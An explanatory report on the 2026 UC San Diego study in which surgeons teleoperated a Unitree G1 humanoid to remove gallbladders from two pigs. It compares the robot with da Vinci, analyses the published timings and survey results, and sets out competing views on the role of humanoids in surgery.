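# General-purpose humanoid robots versus dedicated surgical robots after the July 2026 pig operations

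## Keyhole gallbladder surgery, surgical robots and humanoids

Surgical robots hold and move instruments while a surgeon controls them from a console. Almost all are built only for surgery, and the best known is da Vinci, from the American company Intuitive. A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with a head, two arms and usually legs, intended to work in places laid out for people. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reported that surgeons at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by controlling a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Whether such a robot could do work now done by dedicated machines depends a good deal on what gallbladder removal requires of the instruments and of whatever holds them.

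### The operation

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid the liver makes. It empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which runs from the liver to the intestine. People live well enough without a gallbladder, and surgeons mostly remove it because stones inside it cause pain or inflammation. They usually perform this operation, called a cholecystectomy, by laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, working through small cuts with a camera and long, thin instruments.

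The surgeon first fills the abdomen with carbon dioxide, which lifts the abdominal wall away from the organs and makes room to work. The surgeon then places ports, or trocars, which are tubes that let the instruments pass through the abdominal wall. Surgeons commonly use four, one for the camera and three for instruments. In the pig operations, Liang and colleagues used three ports 5 mm wide and one 12 mm wide.

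The next step is retraction, which means holding tissue out of the way. An assistant grips the far end of the gallbladder and pushes it up over the edge of the liver, while a second grasper pulls the neck outward. Together, these movements stretch open a small area called the hepatocystic triangle. Its sides are the cystic duct, the main bile duct and the underside of the liver, and the artery that feeds the gallbladder usually crosses it. If the retraction slackens, the triangle closes and the cystic duct and artery fold back against nearby tissue.

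At first, fat and a thin membrane cover everything in the triangle. The surgeon dissects this covering away a little at a time, often with an instrument that uses an electric current to cut tissue and seal small blood vessels. If the gallbladder has been inflamed for a long time, the layers may have scarred together, and this step can then require more skill than the rest of the operation.

The surgeon keeps dissecting until they have the critical view of safety, which is required before cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery. For this view, the triangle must be clear of fat and fibrous tissue, the lower part of the gallbladder must be separated from the liver, and the surgeon must see exactly two structures running into the gallbladder. Those structures can then only be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon closes each with small clips and cuts between the clips.

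The surgeon then frees the gallbladder from the liver bed, the shallow hollow in the liver where it sits, by alternately cutting and sealing along the boundary between the two organs. Cutting into the gallbladder spills bile and cutting into the liver causes bleeding, but surgeons can generally manage either problem on the spot. The surgeon puts the freed gallbladder in a bag and removes it through one of the ports.

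Surgeons most fear injuring the main bile duct. Typically, the surgeon mistakes it for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it. Bile then leaks into the abdomen or backs up into the liver. The patient may need a second major operation to join the remaining duct to the intestine, and may have infections, narrowing of the repaired duct or liver damage years later. These complications can follow an operation for a benign complaint, after which most people go home within a day or so.

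A surgeon who has misread the anatomy will cut the wrong duct however accurate the robot is. The main protections against this mistake are exposure, a clear picture and the patience to keep dissecting, so a robot can help by holding tissue steadily and showing the surgeon a good image. Accuracy matters more for the less common injuries, in which an instrument slips or its heat spreads to a duct that the surgeon had identified correctly.

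### The pivot point

A keyhole instrument is a lever that pivots at the port, so when the surgeon's hand moves left or right, or up or down, the tip moves the opposite way. For small movements, the distance the tip travels equals the distance the hand moves multiplied by the length of shaft inside the body and divided by the length outside. With 20 cm inside and 10 cm outside, moving the hand 5 mm to the left moves the tip 10 mm to the right, and a tremor or positioning error at the handle is also doubled at the tip.

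The shaft must also pivot about the point where it crosses the body wall, without shifting sideways there. Engineers call this pivot point the remote center of motion. If the shaft shifts, it drags on muscle and skin, which can bruise or tear the wall and let gas escape around the port. The instrument can move in four ways without shifting this point: it can tilt up and down, tilt from side to side, spin about its own length, and slide in and out. Its jaws can also open and close.

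Four movements are enough to bring the tip to any spot within reach, but the port fixes the direction from which the shaft approaches each spot. A wristed instrument, whose tip bends like a wrist, restores the two missing movements. Surgical robots made such tips familiar, but there are also hand-held versions, in which a linkage transmits the bending of the surgeon's wrist to the tip. The G1 used hand-held instruments of this type.

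The shaft pivots at the port, so the tip can reach a roughly cone-shaped space with its apex there. Liang and colleagues cite earlier design studies which found that a cone 60 to 90 degrees wide at the apex, with the target 10 to 20 cm beyond the port, is enough for most keyhole tasks. A robot arm of ordinary reach can cover this space if the robot stands in the right place relative to the port, but this condition is hard for a small robot to meet.

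A human surgeon keeps the shaft pivoting at the port by feel, because the body wall pushes back when the shaft strays. The G1 has no mechanical pivot to hold the shaft there, so its control software has to calculate where the port is and move the arm accordingly.

### da Vinci

In da Vinci, the geometry of each arm fixes the pivot. The arm is a linkage whose axes of rotation all pass through one point a little way in front of it. Engineers call this point "remote" because no hinge sits there. Before the operation, staff bring the arm up to the patient and attach it to the port so that the point lies within the body wall, a step called docking. From then on the motors can tilt, spin and slide the instrument, but no combination of their movements can push the shaft sideways at the port. A software fault could still send the tip to the wrong place, but it could not shift the pivot as long as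 the patient and the base of the arm stay where they were.

The surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the table, looks into a viewer and holds two hand controllers. Pedals switch control from the instruments to the camera, turn on the electric current, or briefly disconnect the controllers so that the surgeon can return their hands to a comfortable position. The arms are mounted on a unit at the table. Dedicated systems generally have three or four arms and weigh about 1,800 pounds (800 kg), according to *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, UC San Diego's account of the pig operations. One arm carries a camera with two lenses, one for each eye, so the surgeon sees depth. The others carry wristed instruments, which an assistant at the bedside changes during the operation.

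Da Vinci removes the lever effect of plain keyhole instruments. Its software converts the surgeon's hand movements into tip movements, so the tips move in the same direction as the hands and the depth of the instrument no longer alters the scale. The surgeon can also choose the scale. At three to one, moving the hand 3 cm moves the tip 1 cm. The system filters out tremor and can hold an instrument or the camera still for as long as the surgeon likes, which a tired assistant cannot do. Its traditional weakness is touch. On most models, the surgeon judges how hard an instrument is pulling largely by watching the tissue stretch, though the newest model, da Vinci 5, can return some sense of force through certain instruments.

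Of these benefits, only the rigid pivot strictly requires a dedicated surgical robot. Software between the hand controller and the motor does the scaling, tremor filtering and correction of reversed movements, and a stereo camera can feed a headset as easily as a console. A humanoid could therefore provide these other benefits in principle. It is at a disadvantage, though, because Intuitive designs the arm, the instrument and the controller to fit one another, whereas a general-purpose robot has to work with tools whose exact dimensions its programmers may not know.

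The da Vinci system is very widely used, with 11,710 installed at the end of June 2026 (Intuitive, 2026). By the end of September there were 12,094, up 12% in a year, according to SmartArena's *Intuitive Surgical v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 22 %* (2026). Surgeons used them for more than 10,000 operations a day in that quarter, or a little under one per machine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026), citing the company's filing. Intuitive has nearly 7,000 customers in more than 70 countries, according to Bannon's *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). By the end of 2025, surgeons had used da Vinci systems to operate on over 20 million patients, with more than 3.1 million of the operations performed that year, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026).

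Gallbladder removals are part of this growth. MedTech Dive quoted Intuitive's finance chief as saying that after-hours da Vinci operations, such as gallbladder and appendix removals, grew 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Surgeons also remove gallbladders every day without a robot, so a humanoid has to be compared with both dedicated surgical robots and surgery by hand, which is the cheaper of the two.

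### The Unitree G1

Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, did not design the G1 for surgery. It sells the G1 as a "civilian robot" in two versions: a basic one, listed from $16,000, and one called EDU that customers can program. The San Diego team presumably used the EDU version, since they wrote their own control software.

The Unitree robot is 1,320 mm (4 feet 4 inches) tall and weighs about 35 kg (77 pounds) with its battery, according to Unitree's specification. The news site Singularity Hub gives similar figures, but UC San Diego gives 5 feet and 60 pounds. At the specified height, the robot is about as tall as a child of eight or nine, while operating tables and the dry-lab benches on which surgeons practise suit adults.

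| | Basic G1 | G1 EDU |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1,320 mm, about 35 kg | 1,320 mm, slightly over 35 kg |
| Powered joints in the whole body | 23 | 23 to 43 |
| Joints in each arm | 5 | 5, with 2 more at the wrist as an option |
| Maximum load on the arm | about 2 kg | about 3 kg |
| Battery life | about 2 hours | about 2 hours |

The number of joints in the arm matters more than the robot's total. A robot needs at least six independent joints to put its hand at any position and angle, and the basic arm has five. With the two optional wrist joints, the EDU arm has seven, which gives it about the same freedom as a human arm. Keyhole surgery uses up much of that freedom, because the hand must steer the instrument's tip while keeping the shaft on its pivot.

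Unitree warns that the load the arm can carry varies greatly with how far it is extended. Two or three kilograms is more than enough to hold a hand-held instrument, but the arm also has to pull on tissue, sometimes for minutes at a time and in an awkward posture. Two hours of battery would cover one ordinary gallbladder removal but not a surgeon's full day of operations. The head carries a depth camera and a laser scanner, which help a robot find its way around a room.

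The "arm span" of about 0.45 m that Unitree gives for the G1 is more likely the length of a single arm than the full span. The robot is already 450 mm wide when it stands with its arms down, so it must be wider with them stretched out. Liang and colleagues compare the 0.45 m figure with the 1.6 to 1.8 m span of an adult human, which implies that the robot has about a quarter of a person's reach. The G1 does have short arms, and the surgeons who tried it complained about its reach, but the difference is probably a good deal smaller than that.

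Unitree also asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" between the robot and people, but in an operating room the patient lies under the robot's hands and the assistant stands beside it.

### Teleoperation and autonomy

In teleoperation, a person at a console, near or far, controls the robot's movements. In an autonomous operation, software would choose where to grip, what to cut and when the view was good enough to place a clip. Some arrangements fall in between, such as software that carries out one step while a surgeon watches and can stop it.

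The pig operations were teleoperated. A surgeon wore a headset that showed the picture from a stereo camera inside the animal, and moved two hand controllers, with a pedal to connect and disconnect them from the instruments. Many times a second, software converted the surgeon's hand movements into angles for the robot's joints and kept the instrument shaft on its pivot. The surgeon made every surgical decision, including identifying the duct and the artery. da Vinci works on the same principle. Because both machines rely on the same kind of human judgment, they can be compared by their arms, instruments and control.

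Public statements about the project sometimes fail to separate remote operation from autonomy. Michael Yip, an engineer and one of the senior authors, told UC San Diego that "remotely operated and autonomous humanoid robots" could bring surgery to patients who now go without it, and named an autonomous surgical assistant as one of the team's goals. The pig operations provide evidence only about remote operation. An autonomous assistant would have to recognise anatomy and judge when to stop, which the G1's software did not do.

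## What happened in the two pig operations

Both operations took place in UC San Diego's surgical simulation centre, which has operating rooms equipped for both ordinary keyhole surgery and robotic surgery. A veterinarian kept the pigs under general anaesthetic, and the centre's staff helped prepare and drape them. The G1 did only part of the surgery, and people did the rest by hand.

### The people and the robot

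In both operations, surgeons and clinical fellows (qualified surgeons in further training) made the cuts and placed the four ports before the robot touched the animal. Liang and colleagues report using the same port layout as for a gallbladder removal with a dedicated robot. The team attached boards printed with square markers so that the G1's head camera could locate the ports, then moved the robot up to the table. Surgeons and engineers worked together through several rounds of adjustment to find a workable position, shifting the robot, realigning the instruments and checking how far the arms could move them.

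The G1 also wore a harness, which Liang and colleagues describe as a precaution that the system does not need in order to work. They may well be right, but a 35 kg robot that fell while its instruments were inside a patient could do serious harm, and two operations in a harness don't show how likely a fall is.

One senior surgeon controlled the robot from the console in both cases. An assistant at the bedside, either another senior surgeon or a fellow with keyhole experience, held the camera, retracted tissue, cleaned the lens and adjusted the instruments. The G1 has only two arms, so the console surgeon could use at most two instruments and needed the assistant to handle the camera and the rest of the retraction. A surgeon using da Vinci also controls the camera and, on a four-armed model, a third instrument. This difference affects safety because the assistant provided much of the exposure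 that helps prevent cutting the wrong duct.

People also did the clipping, which the G1 has yet to do. The team had no clip applier, the long instrument that places the clips, that fitted the robot. Once the console surgeon had obtained the critical view of safety, the team moved one of the robot's arms out of the way, and a person clipped the duct and the artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. The robot stayed in position and then went back to work, freeing the gallbladder from the liver. Clipping takes only a few minutes, but if the surgeon has misidentified a duct, this is the step that causes the injury.

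The ports shifted relative to the robot after the head camera first located them, because the pigs' breathing moved the abdominal wall and the robot's base drifted slightly. The control software smoothed its estimates of the port positions over time so that a sudden change would not jerk an instrument. The team stopped to recalibrate if a port moved too far, the picture deteriorated or an instrument behaved unexpectedly, and the surgeon could call a halt for any other reason. During these pauses the robot held the instruments still, and the team checked the system before resuming.

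Liang and colleagues had set three grounds in advance for giving up on the robot and converting to ordinary keyhole or open surgery:

- the animal's circulation became unstable;
- the surgeon could not safely continue because the view or the working space was inadequate;
- a technical limitation of the robot prevented safe completion.

### Console time and interruptions

Liang and colleagues timed the stages of each operation and counted the interruptions. The table gives their figures, with times in minutes and seconds and the total for the stages in a separate row.

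| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of robot work to start of dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| Start of dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Critical view of safety to end of clipping (by hand) | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Sum of the four stages | 56:15 | 34:58 |
| Active console time, as published | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Redeployments | 8 | 4 |
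| Pauses longer than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses shorter than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

"Active console time" is the time the surgeon spent directly manipulating the instruments through the robot. In case 1, the stages add up exactly to the published total. In case 2, they add up to 34:58, almost three minutes more than the published 31:59. Leaving out the clipping doesn't explain the difference, because the other three stages add up to 31:39. Liang and colleagues give no explanation, and one of the figures is probably a mistake. The second operation took 43% less console time than the first according to the published totals, and 38% less according to the sums of the stages, so the discrepancy has little effect on the comparison.

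The sums also include the clipping, which nobody did through the robot. Excluding the clipping, the surgeon worked through the G1 for 52:11 in case 1 and, based on the stage times, for 31:39 in case 2.

These figures leave out the time spent placing the ports, positioning the robot, waiting during pauses, bagging the gallbladder and closing the cuts, so none of them is the full length of an operation. Liang and colleagues don't report total operating time, and their counts of interruptions give only a rough idea of it. The long pauses lasted more than three minutes each, so they must have added over six minutes to case 1 and over nine to case 2.

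The true figure may be much higher, because the number of redeployments does not match the number of long pauses. In a redeployment, the team interrupts the operation to recalibrate the robot or move it relative to the ports. Liang and colleagues report that redeployments and instrument changes typically took at least three minutes, and they classed both as long pauses. The eight redeployments in case 1 should then have produced about eight long pauses, but the paper lists two. Perhaps the team counted the first positioning of the robot as a redeployment, or several redeployments fell within one pause, or some were quick. If every redeployment had taken three minutes, the total would have been 24 minutes in case 1 and 12 in case 2.

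Liang and colleagues write that the redeployments did not affect performance during console use. For speed, this is true by definition, because the time they report is time at the controls. They treat the short pauses as normal, which seems fair, since assistants clean lenses and adjust instruments in any keyhole operation. They regard the long pauses as a fault that engineers must fix before anyone uses the system on patients.

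UC San Diego acknowledged in its announcement that the team had to recalibrate the robots several times and that the procedures took much longer than they do with dedicated systems. Shanglei Liu, a surgeon and senior author, expects this to improve. He told the university that early dedicated robots had the same trouble, and that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, while one now takes 30 minutes. The precedent is real, but it comes from a technology that succeeded, and one that later failed would probably have had slow first operations too.

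### Complications

The first operation had no major complications. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bed bled, and the team dealt with both by suction and by sealing the vessels with electric current. Liang and colleagues call both problems minor. Both are common in gallbladder surgery, and neither suggests a danger specific to the robot. UC San Diego did not mention either problem in its announcement.

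Neither operation met the criteria for conversion, and Liang and colleagues describe both as completed robotically. That description is generous, because people did the clipping by hand, although they did so as planned rather than as a rescue. The criteria also leave a lot to judgment, since they set no limit on how many times the team could recalibrate, or how long an animal could wait under anaesthetic, before the robot counted as having failed. The absence of conversions therefore means that the team got the robot working again each time, but it gives little idea of how close either operation came to being abandoned.

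### The staff survey

After the operations, Liang and colleagues surveyed four of the surgeons and trainees who had taken part. Each rated only the jobs they had done, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| What they rated | People answering | Rating | Readiness for clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, port placement and docking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Inserting and attaching instruments at the bedside | 1 | 3 | not asked |
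| Assisting at the bedside | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Comfort of assisting at the bedside | 2 | 3 | not asked |
| Effectiveness of the console | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Intuitiveness of the console | 1 | 4 | not asked |
| How faithfully the instruments followed the surgeon's hands | 1 | 3 | not asked |
| Overall | 4 | not asked | 2.5 |

The overall score for clinical readiness was 2.5, below the middle of the scale. The ratings came from four people who had worked on the project, so if anything they would be expected to be generous. All the console ratings came from one person, presumably the surgeon who did both operations. In their discussion, Liang and colleagues claim that the instruments moved with a fidelity seldom seen in early robotic systems, but the only person who rated fidelity gave it 3 out of 5.

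The written comments are more useful than the scores. The respondents found that dissection went smoothly as long as the robot stayed within its limits. They liked its small size and the console, and thought it was effective at keeping the instruments pivoting at the ports. But the arms could not move far enough or push and pull hard enough, so the team had to keep repositioning the robot and the console surgeon had to be unusually vigilant. The respondents noted that this happened in a gallbladder removal, where the work stays within a small area. A bowel operation, which can take the instruments from one side of the abdomen to the other, would presumably require much more of the arms.

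Yip told Oitzman (2026), in *Beyond da Vinci*, that the G1's arms are too short to use hand-held instruments comfortably, because a surgeon has to reach over the patient's body and sometimes into the space of the person working alongside. Yip thought this was probably the robot's main limitation. A taller humanoid with longer arms might largely solve this problem, and Liang and colleagues suggest trying human-sized robots, though a larger robot would give up some of the space that the G1 saves.

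The robot also overheated occasionally. Liang and colleagues do not specify which parts grew hot or how much time the team lost. The arm motors are a likely source, because an electric motor can draw current and warm up while holding a load still. Holding tissue steady may therefore strain small motors built for lighter and more varied work. Better cooling or stronger motors can reduce the problem, but only the manufacturer can easily make such changes to a ready-made robot.

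The surgeons' remarks to journalists broadly agree with the survey. Liu told Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, that the experience resembled the early days of robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, signal delay and constant repositioning. Ryan Broderick, another surgeon, found the G1 very similar to commercial surgical robots apart from noticeable delay and recalibration, which he said he would expect at this stage. Both also credited the G1 with improving precision and reducing fatigue, as existing surgical robots do. Nobody measured precision or fatigue during the pig operations, so they cannot support either claim.

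### The second robot

According to UC San Diego's announcement, a human surgeon assisted a humanoid in one operation, and two humanoids worked side by side in the other. Liang and colleagues instead write in their manuscript that a second humanoid held the camera and retracted tissue "during a brief interval in the first case", and that a human assistant provided most of the bedside help in both. By their account, neither operation was performed by a pair of robots, and the second involved only one robot.

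The manuscript is the better evidence on this point because it is a detailed record by the people who operated, and it specifies which case the second robot joined and what it did there. Cockerill, who interviewed both Liu and Broderick, also wrote that the team brought in a second robot only briefly. The university's photographs of two G1s standing at the table fit either version, and the announcement may describe a short trial with two robots as a whole operation.

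Most other coverage, including Oitzman's, repeated the university's account. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) repeated it and attributed it to the university. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), written for surgeons, also repeated it and added that a remote surgeon had controlled both robots. All of these reports appear to be based on the same announcement, so they don't independently confirm the account.

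The discrepancy matters because Yip presents humanoids as an answer to the shortage of surgical staff. If two robots had completed an operation together, they would have shown that a machine could replace the assistant at the bedside. The setup Liang and colleagues describe needed a senior surgeon at the console, a second surgeon or a fellow at the table, and engineers to reposition and recalibrate the robot. That is more skilled labour than an ordinary keyhole gallbladder removal takes, as expected for a first attempt. An assistant robot would also need someone to control it, and if each robot needed its own surgeon, the hospital would not reduce its staffing needs. The manuscript does not identify who controlled the second G1 during its short appearance.

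Reports also differ on who sat at the console. Liang and colleagues mention a single, unnamed senior surgeon. Cockerill identifies the surgeon as Broderick, and a photograph in UC San Diego's announcement shows him at the console. But the text of that announcement describes Liu as controlling the robot "during the study", and Healthcare in Europe's reprint, *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery*, names Liu in the caption to its console photograph. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, describes two surgeons controlling the robot. Most likely, Broderick performed both operations, and Liu either used the robot at another point in the project or controlled the second robot. If they shared the console, comparing the times of the two operations would be even less meaningful.

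The most misleading publicity was probably the headline of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. Doctors were present throughout, and one stood at the table. The text directly under the headline correctly explained that skilled surgeons had controlled the robots' movements.

The two senior authors differ about precision. Liu told the university that an operation by a teleoperated humanoid is just as precise as one with a dedicated surgical robot. Yip told Oitzman that the G1 will not be as accurate as a da Vinci, though it was accurate enough to complete the whole procedure. The team's bench measurements fit Yip's account, not Liu's. Completing an operation is a poor test of precision because a surgeon watching the instrument tip on a screen can correct a good deal of error as it arises.

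### How far two animals go

Before July 2026, nobody had shown that a general-purpose humanoid could hold keyhole instruments through ports in a living animal and dissect a gallbladder with them. The G1 did so under a surgeon's control. One of the two operations would have been enough to show that this is possible. Broderick told ABC News that it "absolutely worked" as a proof of concept, which is a reasonable verdict.

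Two operations are too few to show much about how often something would go wrong. If each operation independently has a chance *p* of needing conversion, the chance of no conversions in two is (1 − *p*)². Even if half of all such operations needed converting, a team would complete its first two without a conversion a quarter of the time. The usual 95% upper limit on *p*, the value at which two operations with no conversions would have only a 5% chance, is about 78%.

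Rare injuries are even harder to assess from two operations. A complication that occurs in one operation in 200 would be absent from both 99% of the time. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, surgeons would need about 600 operations in a row without the complication. No one expects that of a first study, but the most feared injury in gallbladder surgery is rare, and the pig operations provide almost no evidence about how likely it is.

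Liang and colleagues also report no follow-up of the animals, so their results cover only what the team could see during the operations. Heat from the dissecting instrument can weaken the wall of a duct that looks intact when the surgeon finishes, and the duct may leak days later. A clip can also slip, though here that would reflect on the person who placed it.

The paper does not mention any disease in the pigs' gallbladders. The scarring that surgeons find in some patients would probably require more force and more changes of angle, and the survey respondents found the G1 lacking in both.

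Only one surgeon used the robot on animals, so its performance also cannot be separated from the surgeon's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that delay and inaccuracy demand more skill from the operator, and an experienced surgeon may have compensated for weaknesses that a less experienced one could not. The same surgeon did not remove a gallbladder from a similar pig with da Vinci or by hand, so there is no baseline for the console times.

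In the second case, the surgeon reached the critical view of safety 6:19 after starting dissection, compared with 15:42 in the first. The team also redeployed the robot half as often, and one survey respondent thought the system had worked better. Learning could plausibly explain some of the improvement, but so could other differences between the cases. The second pig may have had less fat around its ducts, or the bedside assistant may have been a different person. The engineers may have found a better position for the robot, which would be an improvement in setup rather than in the surgeon's skill. The first case also included the trial with the second robot, which could have added time.

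People did the clipping by hand in both operations, so it offers a crude check on whether the faster second operation reflects learning. Clipping was also quicker the second time, by 45 seconds or 18%. Part of that small difference may come from practice at getting the robot's arm out of the way, but one animal can also be easier to operate on than another. Long pauses rose from two to three, and the bile spill and the bleeding both happened in the faster operation. The surgeon may have been working more quickly and less carefully, or may have been unlucky, and two cases are too few to tell. Showing learning would require a run of consecutive operations, preferably by several surgeons with the same setup, with total operating time and complications measured as well as minutes at the console.

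Liu expects the technique to mature much faster than the first surgical robots did. He told Cockerill that the team went from conception to live surgery in nine months, while those robots took decades to reach the same point. That speed is impressive, but the team bought the robot and the wristed instruments ready-made, and its hand controllers were of the type in the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform built from da Vinci hardware. Combining these parts was quick because other people had spent decades developing them. Giving the robot longer reach, stronger arms and a pivot that does not drift is a different kind of problem, and the speed of building the first system is a poor guide to how long that will take.

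## Three views on what humanoids should do in surgery

People who accept the pig operations as a proof of concept still disagree about what humanoids should do in surgery. The San Diego team wants them to operate eventually. Defenders of dedicated machines would leave operating to robots such as da Vinci, because they expect a tool built for one job to do it more accurately and safely. Other researchers want humanoids to assist, for example by fetching supplies or passing instruments, while surgeons operate by hand or with a dedicated robot. The San Diego researchers also expect humanoids to assist before they operate, so the dispute is mostly about their eventual role.

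### The case for humanoids that operate

In July 2025, a year before the San Diego team published its study of the pig operations, Michael Yip proposed foundation models as the way forward for autonomous robotic surgery in *The robot will see you now* (Yip, 2025). These are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. For robots, the data can include recordings of many different machines doing many different jobs.

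UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises Yip's reasoning. Today's surgical robots are expensive, suit a narrow range of tasks and need highly trained doctors to run them, so hospitals can't meet growing demand just by buying more. Collecting enough data to train AI to operate these robots would cost too much, especially if practising surgeons had to produce it, and data from real operations raise privacy problems. Companies building humanoids for industry already have data and models for general handling skills. Yip proposes giving surgical robots arms and many-fingered hands like those of industrial humanoids, so that they can use the same models.

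Yip also argues that a hospital can't justify a special robot for every small job, such as holding an ultrasound probe, but might buy one machine that does many of them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the same humanoid could help at the bedside and carry supplies around the hospital, which would spread its cost over more work. They concede that humanoids may be cheap partly because their makers have not faced the regulatory and liability costs that makers of surgical robots bear.

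The surgeons put more weight on access. Liu told UC San Diego that a humanoid would be easy to deploy in rural areas, on the battlefield and even in space, and Yip added search and rescue. *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group, similarly justified choosing a humanoid because it could work in an existing operating room without extensive alterations.

Remote control does less for a shortage of surgeons than this argument suggests. It lets a surgeon operate on patients in a town that has none, but an hour of surgery still takes an hour of the surgeon's time. To relieve a national shortage, the robots would have to do some of the work themselves, so much of Yip's case depends on autonomy.

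Yip does not expect a humanoid to outperform da Vinci at the surgery da Vinci was built for. He described it to Oitzman as "a potentially good platform for many things, but an expert at nothing". For his argument to hold, the robot only has to be accurate enough to operate safely and useful enough elsewhere to make up for the gap in surgical performance.

Elon Musk has made a much bolder claim for Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing. In November 2025 he said that it would have a "level of precision that is frankly superhuman" and could carry out any medical procedure, according to Becker's *Tesla robot will perform ‘superhuman’ surgeries, Elon Musk says*. Two months later he predicted that it would surpass the best human surgeons within three years. An expert quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* thought him too optimistic, because robots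 would need years of comparative testing before they could work on people. In Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026), a surgical trainee recalled initially laughing at the prediction.

The pig operations lend very little support to Musk's timetable, because a surgeon made every decision in them and Musk's robot would have to operate without one. He does have a serious point about supply, because training a surgeon takes many years, whereas factories can build robots in large numbers.

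Some of the San Diego researchers have commercial ties, though these don't all favour humanoids. Liang and colleagues disclose that Yip co-founded Channel Robotics and runs a consulting business. Broderick advises Stryker, Johnson & Johnson MedTech and Distalmotion, which all make or are developing dedicated surgical robots.

### The case for dedicated machines

Few people have argued publicly for leaving robotic surgery to dedicated machines, perhaps because hospitals already do, but the engineering case is strong. The G1 lacks da Vinci's mechanical pivot and matched instruments, so it depends on a camera's estimate of the port's position and on manual measurements of another company's instrument. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the robot's inaccuracy to errors in these estimates and measurements.

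They recommend using instruments with known geometry and finding better ways to locate the port. Both seem sensible, as do the longer, stronger arms the surgeons wanted. But each change makes the humanoid more like a dedicated surgical robot, and a manufacturer that made all these changes might lose the low price that comes from selling one model to everybody.

A dedicated machine should also be easier to verify. A da Vinci arm is a fixed mechanism with known instruments and a known range of movement. A humanoid also has legs, balancing software and perhaps recently added skills, any of which could affect the operation. A hospital could remove some of that risk by locking the legs and freezing the software during surgery, but the robot would then be general-purpose only between operations.

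Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, says today's humanoids "will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the huge sums that investors are spending on their training (Fortune, 2026). One obstacle is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light contact, most densely packed towards the fingertips.

Brooks was writing about humanoids in general, and his objection applies little to the pig operations, because the surgeon supplied the skill and surgeons have long operated through da Vinci systems that gave them almost no sense of touch. It applies much more to the many-fingered autonomous robot that Yip proposed in 2025, which would have to learn how firmly to hold an instrument and how hard to pull on tissue. Data from factories would help little if the factory robots could barely sense what they were holding.

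Intuitive's answer to Yip's argument about data is the more than 20 million operations performed with da Vinci, which the company describes as a foundation for surgical AI. Its researchers built a dataset from surgical videos that records surgeons' reasoning as well as what happens on screen. In early tests, models that used the dataset did significantly better than general-purpose AI on tasks that require an understanding of surgery.

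The company ran those tests itself, and answering questions about an operation is very different from moving an instrument. Still, the results suggest that surgical data are valuable, and a company with thousands of robots in hospitals is better placed to collect them than a maker of walking robots.

### The case for humanoids that assist

A Johns Hopkins University team came to a more modest view after having a G1 hold the camera during sinus surgery on a cadaver. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) see "complementary rather than competing roles" for humanoids and other surgical robots. They think a humanoid's advantages are its versatility and its fit with rooms and routines designed for people. The surgeon they interviewed agreed, saying that surgical teams already know how to make room for another person.

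The surgeon was most interested in a robot that could pass instruments or perform a routine examination by itself with an endoscope (a camera on a tube). The surgeon also wanted the robot to warn of a fault in advance and withdraw from the patient in a controlled way. But the surgeon pointed out that an operation can't continue if the robot holding the camera has to withdraw, so even a robot that only assists can put a patient at risk.

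Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, are more cautious still. They propose that humanoids earn their way towards the patient, meeting safety thresholds set in advance before each step:

1. In the laboratory, the robot shows that it can recognise, grasp and hand over objects.
2. Developers test whether those skills carry over to new surroundings, using simulations and perhaps work in homes and elderly care.
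3. The robot works in a realistic mock operating room with no patient.
4. In a real hospital, it starts with cleaning and with preparing the room between operations.
5. It then takes on some work of the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and manages equipment, and the scrub nurse, who keeps the instruments sterile and passes them to the surgeon.

Kernbach and colleagues would keep the robot out of high-risk surgical work until it has proved itself at all the earlier stages. They start with tasks away from the operating table because many complications in the operating room have little to do with the surgeon's manual skill. Equipment goes missing or breaks, staff are short, or people misunderstand one another. A robot that reliably fetched the right item might prevent some of this harm, though nobody has shown that a humanoid would.

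The two groups disagree about whether a humanoid should hold the camera. Cho and colleagues put a humanoid in the role of surgical assistant, which Kernbach and colleagues consider an unsuitable starting point. Yip lists holding the camera among the first jobs a humanoid might do.

| Job | Yip and the San Diego team | Cho and colleagues | Kernbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, fetching and setting up | Useful extra work | Suitable | First job in a hospital |
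| Passing instruments | Early job | Attractive in the near term | Later, after success in simpler jobs |
| Holding the camera inside a patient | Early job | Tried on a cadaver | Not a starting point |
| Operating | Later, at first under a surgeon's control | A role for other robots | Only after success at every earlier stage |

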